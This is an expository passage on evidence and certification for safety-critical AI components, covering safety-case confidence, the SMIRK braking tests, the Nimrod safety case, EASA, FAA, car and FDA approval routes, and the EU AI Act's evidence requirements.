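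The third step can use numbers. In the earlier example of a test with 1,000 pedestrians, a brake that misses 5% passes 83% of the time, while one that misses more than the permitted 7% passes at most 5% of the time. A pass is therefore at least 16 times as likely for the good brake as for the bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager signs 98% of sound reports and 80% of unsound ones. A signature is only about 1.2 times as likely on a sound report, so it is very weak evidence that the report is sound. *Assurance 2.0* uses comparisons of this kind, called confirmation measures, to judge how strongly evidence supports a claim.

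In the fourth step, SMIRK's internal test and its verification count as two tests of the network but not as two tests of the simulator, because the same simulator produced all the images.

Some doubts will remain after the sixth step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns general-purpose models, sorts them into four groups: gaps in the logic, weak evidence, valid reasoning that does not fit the context of use, and outside events beyond the developer's control. The last group requires monitoring after release because further work on the document will not remove those doubts.

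### True evidence for a claim that fails

The SMIRK test in which the woman runs towards the car from 20 metres away shows why the third step matters. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK recognised her in the first possible image and started emergency braking with a delay of 0.0 seconds.

The car had been travelling at 16 metres per second and still hit her at 15.99. The team's rationale for the system requirement says that if a collision is inevitable, the car will slow down to make it less severe, which a reduction of 0.01 metres per second does not achieve.

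The laws of motion do not explain the result. The woman ran at 3 metres per second, so if the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the start, the gap after t seconds would have been

20 − 19t + 4t² metres

This reaches zero after about 1.6 seconds, by which time the car would have slowed to 3.4 metres per second. Even with half the braking force, it would have slowed to about 11 metres per second. The recorded loss of speed corresponds to roughly a thousandth of a second of full braking, so the brakes had almost no effect before the impact.

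The delay of 0.0 seconds cannot show this, because the team measured it from when the radar first reported a time to collision below four seconds. If the radar reported the woman too late, or the brakes responded slowly to the signal, the measured delay would still be zero. The published results do not show whether either of these happened.

The evidence is true, and it supports the claim that SMIRK recognises a pedestrian quickly once the radar has reported one, but not the claim that SMIRK makes unavoidable collisions less severe. The impact speed is a rebutting defeater for the second claim. A better test would start timing when the simulator's own record shows the woman less than four seconds away, and would require a minimum reduction in speed wherever the distance allows one.

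### Putting numbers on confidence

Suppose a claim depends on five premises, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 95% overall, the assessor would need about 99% confidence in each.

Independence is often doubtful, since one bad simulator can undermine several premises at once. A more cautious method is to add up the probabilities that each premise is false. For five premises with a 5% chance each, the sum is 25%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 75%, however they depend on each other. If the premises are either all true or all false, it is 95%.

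None of these figures is the probability that the system is safe. A system can be safe even if one premise is false, and it can be unsafe even if all five are true, because the argument may have overlooked a hazard. Using the product also gives developers an incentive to omit premises. Raising one premise from 95% to 99% raises the product from 77% to about 81%, but deleting that premise raises it slightly more.

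*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines 12 published methods. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

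*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, as CUBICS does, and shows in an example that confidence in the top claim falls as confidence in one assumption falls. A method should behave this way, but the result does not help an assessor decide whether 0.6 is the right degree of belief in the assumption. The example also labels one case "Full Uncertainty" but gives it the values for total disbelief, which shows how easy it is to get the inputs wrong.

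*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the view of Assurance 2.0's proponents that confidence has three sides: the positive support for a claim, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain. They do not base the decision on a single number. NCC Group (2024) states in a presentation that the purpose of the calculations is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". This seems the right use for them, because an assessor can vary each premise to find the one that matters most and spend the remaining effort there. A rule that accepted any case above 90% would encourage developers to adjust the premises to reach that figure.

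### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss for the British government. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for it, with QinetiQ in an independent role.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the findings quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Most of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The executive summary of his report, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says this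 assumption turned the task into a paperwork exercise, and calls the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

Thirty years of flying is evidence, but it does not establish that there was no catastrophic fire risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours and the design caused such a fire once every 300,000 hours on average. The chance of seeing no fire in that time would be 37%, so a clean record would have been unsurprising even though the risk existed. The record also came largely from younger aircraft, and Haddon-Cave lists the neglect of ageing among the safety case's faults.

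In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) also criticised the safety case's length and obscure language, the lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that looked only at process. He had proposed the name "Risk Case", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the accompanying principles, including that the document should be succinct, home-grown and proportionate.

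Risktec, a consultancy, argues against the conclusion that safety cases are useless. It points out that the military had required them only since 2002, that other industries had already struggled with the same problems, and that a safety case is worthless unless safety is part of everyday engineering and operations. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

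This defence is reasonable but hard to test, because its supporters can describe any safety case that fails as badly made. The argument from SRI's report is stronger. If the Nimrod team had written "30 years of flying show that the risk of fire is acceptable" as an explicit claim, a reviewer could have asked how many hours the fleet had flown and what had changed since, questions that a checklist does not prompt.

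The people who write a safety case are badly placed to search for its defeaters. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The search should therefore go to people who gain nothing from approval and have the time and authority to block it. Independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent participant and still failed.

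## How certifiers of aircraft, cars and medical devices decide

Aviation authorities approve a design before it flies, working mostly from lists of objectives. European car regulators approve vehicles before sale, while American regulators act after sale. Medical device reviewers mainly assess how well a device performs on patient data.

| | Aircraft | Cars | Medical devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
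| Who decides | EASA or the FAA | Europe: a national approval authority. US: the manufacturer | The FDA |
| File | Plans, a summary of the completed work, an index of exact versions | Europe: system description, safety documents, test reports. US: none before sale | Device description, test results, proposed labelling |
| Compulsory evidence | Whatever meets the objectives for the software's level | Europe: prescribed tests, plus a safety audit for automated driving. US: compliance with federal standards | Performance data that suit the risk, often with a comparison to an earlier device |
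| Independent checks | Sampling of records, witnessed tests, flight tests | Europe: tests by an appointed laboratory. US: spot tests of cars on sale | Review of the maker's data, some inspections |
| Refusal or condition | Unresolved findings, operating restrictions | Europe: no approval, or a limited one. US: recall | Rejection, a narrower use, extra controls |

### How an aviation authority reviews software

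An applicant for conventional flight software first submits a plan for meeting each objective of DO-178C. The authority's staff or its delegates then review the project at several stages. They trace a sample of requirements through to the code and test results instead of repeating every test, and look further if a link is missing.

Outright refusals are rare, because the authority raises findings during the review and withholds its approval until the applicant has resolved them. It may also approve a system with restrictions, such as forbidding pilots to use it below a certain height. These restrictions differ from "special conditions", which are extra requirements that the authority writes when a design has novel features that the existing rules do not cover. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already using special conditions to apply its machine-learning guidance to certification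 projects.

### EASA's learning assurance

That guidance adds a method called learning assurance. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions taken to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, work on inputs it has not seen before and tolerate disturbances.

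Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests to the finished system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which turns the drawing into a W. The process appears in Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the European and American approaches by engineers from three aerospace companies. For a network that recommends a cruising altitude, it would run roughly like this:

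1. The engineers write requirements for the network and define its operating domain, such as the range of aircraft weights, altitudes and winds.
2. They specify, collect and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They train the network before it enters service.
4. They test the trained network on the independent data, which completes the first V.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
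6. They test the installed network and then the whole system against the original requirements.

Step 5 fills a gap in the older standards, which check each piece of software or hardware against its own specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that these checks cannot confirm that the installed network still behaves like the trained one.

Some of the objectives are very demanding. Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. One way to get such a limit is to test on n independent cases drawn from the operating conditions. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 95% confidence,

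true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(20) / (2n))

For 10,000 cases the margin is 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the network's internal structure. The exact binomial method gives a smaller margin when errors are rare. Another way is to calculate the limit from the training results and the network's complexity. Classical limits of this kind grow with the number of weights, and for a network with far more weights than training examples they usually exceed 100%, which makes them useless to a certifier. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis. EASA concedes that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

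Two other objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, concern whether the data and the tests cover the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggested method of dividing the domain into boxes and checking the amount of data and the network's stability in each. This becomes impractical as the number of characteristics of the domain grows. Six characteristics with ten bands each make a million boxes. Ten million test cases would then average ten per box, and ten cases without an error support only a 26% upper bound on the error rate in that box.

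EASA also wants developers and crews to have explanations suited to their needs of the network's outputs. If nobody can explain the network well enough, the applicant has to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a runtime monitor.

### Why the most critical functions are excluded

EASA will not initially accept learned components that contain software or hardware at Level A or B, the two most critical levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only Level D. Developers may not lower the level of a machine-learning item on the grounds that it is a small part of a larger system.

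The failure rates that authorities usually tolerate in large aircraft suggest why the line falls between Levels B and C. For the kind of failure associated with each level, the rate is about one in 100,000 flight hours for Level C, one in 10 million for Level B and one in a billion for Level A. Demonstrating one of these rates with 95% confidence takes about three times that many hours without a failure. A developer could run 300,000 hours in a simulator, if the authority trusts the simulator, but 30 million hours is much harder and three billion is infeasible. Conventional software has the same problem with testing, but its developers can rely on traceability and structural coverage instead.

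EASA uses a separate scale for how much authority a system has. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At AI Level 2, it can act under a person's full oversight, and at AI Level 3, it has full authority, with or without remote monitoring. The scale does not measure how bad a failure would be. A system that only gives advice can still be dangerous if the crew cannot tell when the advice is wrong.

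### The proposed European rules

EASA's guidance is not yet a general rule. NPA 2025-07 (a Notice of Proposed Amendment, EASA's form of consultation on new rules) would turn much of it into detailed specifications, in response to the EU AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them.

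EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal limits how critical AI systems may be at first and bars safety-related ones from learning in operation. Developers would instead retrain a system offline and release the new version through a controlled change process. They would also have to define performance indicators and monitor for deviations in service. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, lists further exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools whose output no person checks independently.

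The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that the rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions. EASA's restrictions meet part of this objection, but its AI Level 2 allows automatic actions under supervision. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the supervisor has enough time and information to notice a mistake. An explanation of the network would not by itself provide either.

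The first proposal is generic, and a second will fit it into the existing rules for areas such as airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic management. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on the second proposal for early 2026, but in September Ryan still described that proposal as future work.

| Document | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
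| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published on 3 June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Generic specifications for trustworthy AI | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 and EASA's responses were pending in September; decision planned for 2027 |
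| Second proposal | Rules for each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026; final rules planned for 2027 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Joint industry standard for machine learning | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

EASA (2026) says Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Applicants who need approval before the rules are final will still have to agree on special conditions for their own projects.

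### The joint standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE has been working on it since 2019, with industry, universities and the authorities taking part. Like EASA, the committee uses a W-shaped process. The process starts with the requirements for the aircraft system. The new standard then covers the data and the trained model, and existing standards cover writing the onboard software and building the hardware.

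The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and nothing above Level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. Air traffic control software has its own scale, and slides from August 2025 show the draft including software up to SWAL 2, the second most critical level. That is one level above what EASA said in 2024 it would accept at first, so a developer could follow the standard and still have no way to get approval.

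The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a meeting due on 7 December. The document on use cases, which should show developers how to apply the standard to real functions, is now due in June 2027 instead of the second quarter of 2026.

After the standard is published, EASA and the FAA must each recognise it in their own guidance, as they did with DO-178C, before it becomes an accepted route to certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries that the standard may not be ready in time for the European rules. The FAA objects to the standard's emphasis on the development process.

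### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps existing certification processes wherever they are adequate and starts with less critical functions. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that, unlike EASA's roadmap, it has no timetable. In *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine-learning work, the FAA acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine-learning systems. It addresses this one project at a time through issue papers, which record what each applicant must show and how.

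The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model itself and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA has described to industry. The examples here are for an altitude adviser.

| Characteristic | Question for the altitude adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its recommendations match the correct ones in the data? |
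| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its operating domain, and what does it do outside it? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How sure are the developers of that figure? |
| Sensitivity | Does a small change in wind cause a large change in the recommendation? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid combination of inputs? |

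The FAA's concern about relying on process seems justified, because the same training process can produce a good network on one run and a worse one on the next. But process records are still needed to show that the test flights were kept out of the training data. In practice the two agencies may want much the same evidence, with the FAA giving more weight to tests of the finished network.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an American research study, examines a neural network at Level A, which is stricter than Level C. It uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to a fixed list of objectives. The applicant argues that the specification captures what people need, that the system does what the specification requires, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last is the hardest to show for a neural network,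 because nobody can identify which parts are extra. The study does not commit the FAA to approving such a system.

### What has been approved so far

The clearest public case is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose the function for a trial because it is only Level D and the pilot always decides which altitude to fly.

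Collins submitted a white paper describing the network, its operating domain, its training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that machine learning can be certified under existing processes.

The agreement settles only which evidence would be sufficient, and does not approve the finished product. The function is also an unusually easy case, because the conventional algorithm can presumably serve as a test oracle, so Collins could compare the two on as many flights as it liked. Developers of a network that detects runways in camera images have no such algorithm to compare it with.

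In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025 but did not say which functions would be approved. The documented progress therefore concerns advisory functions at Level D, and EASA currently allows nothing above Level C.

### Cars: type approval and self-certification

In the EU, a carmaker applies to the approval authority of a member state, such as Germany's KBA. An appointed laboratory, called a technical service, carries out or witnesses the prescribed tests. If the authority approves the type, the carmaker can sell it throughout the EU but must keep showing that the cars it builds match the approved design.

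Many of the tests come from UN regulations. Under Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking, a car has to react to a pedestrian dummy that crosses the road at 5 km/h, and at most 10% of the test runs may fail. This checks the complete car on a real track, which was never done for SMIRK, but the number of runs is small. If a car failed two of 20 independent runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 28%. Tests with the dummy also provide little evidence about how the car would react to road workers or wheelchair users.

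UN Regulation 157 was the first to cover a system that drives without constant supervision. It entered into force in January 2021 for keeping a car in its motorway lane at up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. One requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

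The formula in Regulation 157 assumes a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². If the car is 10 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres: 3.5 metres for reacting and 8.3 for braking. A tester can check this limit exactly, unlike a requirement to "drive safely". The regulation also includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, because a few track tests cannot cover everything that happens on a motorway. In December 2021, the KBA granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval, for speeds up to 60 km/h.

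A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general. It would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports on vehicles in use. The UN forum for vehicle rules had scheduled its adoption for June 2026. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it enters into force, so even on that schedule it could not apply before about the end of 2026.

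The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards and submit no file before sale. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, buys some cars to test, investigates defects and can order a recall. The standards were written mostly for particular equipment and behaviours, and none covers the overall competence of an automated driver. States can restrict what happens on their roads, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. American regulators therefore often act on evidence from use, after the public has been exposed to the risk.

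### What the car industry's standards add

Neither system includes detailed guidance for engineers on building a safety argument for a neural network. Four voluntary standards help with this, and SMIRK's problems illustrate which part of this task each one covers.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, such as a broken camera cable. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often driving conditions make it dangerous and whether the driver can control it. The rating determines how rigorous their work must be.

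**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an example, because it was working as designed when it rejected images of a road worker. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI components. It includes requirements on data sets, which would be relevant to the lack of children in SMIRK's training data.

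UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. It has long lists of topics that a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance. For example, an assessor could ask why a safety case does not mention wheelchair users, but would still have to judge whether the answer is good enough.

A company can follow all four and still build a car that performs badly, because they mostly govern how the company finds and argues about risks. They are most valuable where the law requires little, which is also where companies can most easily ignore them.

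### Medical devices: performance on patients

The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, and the route depends mainly on the device's risk and whether a similar device exists. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a new type of device with low or moderate risk can file a De Novo request. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

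In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended what makers of AI devices should submit. The list includes:

- a description of the model, its inputs and outputs, and how doctors will use it;
- the sources of the training and test data, and how the maker kept them apart;
- how experts established the correct answers;
- performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients;
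- plans for monitoring the device in use.

Reviewers examine these results and can pause the review while they wait for more information, but they do not normally run the device on their own images. If they are not convinced, they can find the device "not substantially equivalent" or decline a De Novo request. They can also restrict the intended use, or attach special controls that later devices of the same type must also meet. A maker can get some future updates approved at the same time through a predetermined change control plan.

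The evidence for IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, is a strong example of this kind. The system detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting the images. Its developers tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and compared its results with diagnoses from an independent reading centre. It found 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease, or 87.4%, which was above the target of 85%. However, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 83%, so the trial does not show at that confidence level that the true rate exceeds 85%. The FDA limited the device to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease.

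Few devices have evidence like this. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and several teams have studied the summaries the agency publishes with its decisions. In 2021, Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices and found that 126 had been tested only in retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier. The summaries for 59 devices did not give the sample size, and the median for the others was 300 patients or images. Only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned results for demographic groups.

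Later studies found similar gaps. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) could not find published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices, and only 22 had a randomised trial. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

A number missing from a summary does not prove that the test was not done, because FDA reviewers see a much fuller confidential file. The studies are therefore weak evidence that the FDA approves untested devices, but strong evidence that hospitals cannot check whether a device will work for their patients. The small tests are a problem in any case. Suppose a test includes 300 patients, half of whom have the disease, and the device misses 15 of those 150. The upper bound on its miss rate is about 15%. If one in ten of the sick patients belongs to a minority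 group, the test includes only 15 sick patients from that group, and even if the device misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate for the group is 18%.

The 510(k) route adds another weakness because each device needs to match only an earlier one, which may itself have passed by comparison with a still earlier one. Small losses in performance can add up along the chain, and the first device may have had a rather different purpose from the latest one.

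### What each approach catches and misses

Fixed objectives help reviewers find work that developers skipped. An aviation reviewer with a list will notice if the developers never checked the labels or never tested the network on the aircraft's own computer. Applicants also know in advance what they must deliver, and two reviewers should reach similar conclusions. But a list reflects the problems known when it was written. DO-178C was a mature standard when neural networks arrived, and its structural coverage objective was almost worthless for them. ED-324 could have the same problem if developers move to methods that its first issue does not cover.

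Fixed tests for cars share these strengths and also check the product itself. But manufacturers know the tests beforehand and can tune a car to them.

An argued case can deal with a new design because the developers have to explain why their evidence is relevant. This can expose problems that a list would miss, such as a camera test whose results don't apply to the camera in the product. But an argued case depends heavily on its reviewers. For example, people who already believed the Nimrod aircraft was safe accepted a long, confident document arguing that it was.

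Clinical performance data measure how often a device is right, which is what matters most to a patient. They can reveal a bad product even if its development records show no flaws. They work well for diagnosis because diseases are common enough to count, but they would work poorly for an aircraft function that must not fail even once in ten million hours. They also provide little evidence about how a device performs for small groups of patients or at hospitals whose scanners were not in the study.

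These strengths complement each other, so a certifier should want all of them for a critical learned component: objectives to make sure the basic work is complete, an argument that links that work to the hazards, and results from the finished product. The applicant usually chooses and supplies most of the data, which is a weakness in all the sectors to some degree, and more paperwork would not fix it. Track tests and witnessed flights help, but they cover only a few situations. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that the authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. A good way to assess a learned component independently is to use a test set that the developers have never seen.

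## What evidence the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in most fields, whereas the rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices each cover one kind of product. It requires the most evidence from providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, and the first now start in December 2027.

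Software that ranks job applicants is a useful example, because it can do serious harm without physically injuring anyone.

### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and biometric identification. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. Some systems on the list are exempt from the duties because they perform only a narrow task, such as converting CVs into a common format. The provider must document why the exemption applies. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so the exemption does not cover software that predicts how well applicants would do the job.

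Annex I of the Act lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside assessment of a product and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

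The evidence duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are in a separate part of Annex I, or to machinery, which the amendment moved there. Legislators and agencies are to write matching requirements into the laws for each sector, so a real car with a braking system like SMIRK would still go through type approval.

### The evidence each article demands

| Step | Article | What the provider of the ranking software needs |
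|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A list of foreseeable harms, such as rejecting qualified older applicants, with measures against each and test results |
| Data governance | 10 | Records of where the applications and labels came from; checks for bias and gaps |
| Technical documentation | 11 and Annex IV | One file that demonstrates compliance |
| Logging | 12 | Automatic records of the system's operation |
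| Instructions | 13 | The measured accuracy, known limits and correct use |
| Human oversight | 14 | Evidence that recruiters can understand a ranking and overrule it |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 15 | Test results, including attempts to cheat with hidden text in a CV |
| Quality management | 17 | Written procedures for design, testing, data and changes |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A completed internal check or a notified body's certificates |
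| Declaration and CE marking | 47 and 48 | A signed statement of compliance and the mark |
| Monitoring in use | 72 and 73 | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |

Annex IV details what the file must contain, including the design choices, the origin and labelling of the data, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also give the accuracy for the specific groups the system will be used on, and explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate. Much of this overlaps with the artefacts in SMIRK's safety case, but the Act doesn't require a structured argument connecting these items.

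Smaller companies may submit the same content on a simplified form. If the provider builds on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

### Testing against a threshold set in advance

Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined before testing. This stops them from choosing a threshold after they have seen the results.

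Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider allows the software to leave at most 10% of suitable applicants off the shortlist, and wants to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit for every age group. In a test with 2,000 suitable applicants, the software leaves out 120, or 6%. The upper confidence bound is about 7%, which is within the limit. But only 50 of these applicants are over 60, and the software leaves out four of them, or 8%. With so few applicants, the upper bound is 17%, which is above the limit. The provider therefore needs to test the software on more suitable applicants over 60 before claiming that it meets the limit for them. The Act does not prescribe the 10% limit or the 95% confidence level.

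The test also depends on who decided which applicants were suitable. If the labels come from past hiring decisions in which recruiters rejected older people, software that does the same will get a high score. Article 10 requires providers to look for such bias. One way is to have several recruiters judge the same applications with all signs of age removed.

To check for ethnic bias, the provider may need data that EU law normally protects. The amended Act allows providers to use such data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Other parties must not get access, and the provider must delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These safeguards are sensible, but they make it hard for a later reviewer to recalculate the results, so the provider should keep detailed totals for each group.

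### Internal control or a notified body

Under internal control, the provider checks its own work. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendment set out which systems need which:

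| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | Internal control |
| Biometrics | The provider's choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices and other products under the first part of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, extended to the AI Act's requirements |
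| A product that also appears in Annex III | The product law's procedure |

The ranking software therefore needs only internal control. The provider signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The mark is the provider's own statement, though employers may take it as a sign of independent testing. Authorities can demand the file later, when the software may already have rejected thousands of people.

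The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other uses in Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Limited capacity among notified bodies is a fair reason to start with internal control, but it is not evidence that the provider's judgement is reliable, and the Nimrod safety case is a reason to be cautious about relying on that judgement.

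### What a notified body may demand to see

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular system. Its powers increase in steps:

1. It examines the documentation and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
2. It can require more evidence or further tests.
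3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The 2026 amendment confirms that these powers also apply to AI in products such as medical devices, and adds an assessment of the quality management system.

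The third power goes further than the FDA's usual review of the maker's data. It could make assessments less dependent on the applicant's evidence if notified bodies have suitable test data and people who can use it. The amendment includes a list of codes meant to match bodies to systems. For instance, a body that wants to assess software for detecting strokes on brain scans would need the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images.

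A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans are similar.

### The deadlines after the 2026 amendment

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
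| 28 January 2028 | Last day for notified bodies that assess AI under existing product laws to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Legislators justified the delay mainly by the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Except for those intended for public authorities, systems already on the market at the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells its first copy of the ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without producing the file. This gives providers a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

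### What EN 18286 covers

The Act's requirements are general, and European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request through their joint committee, JTC 21. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

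EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision.

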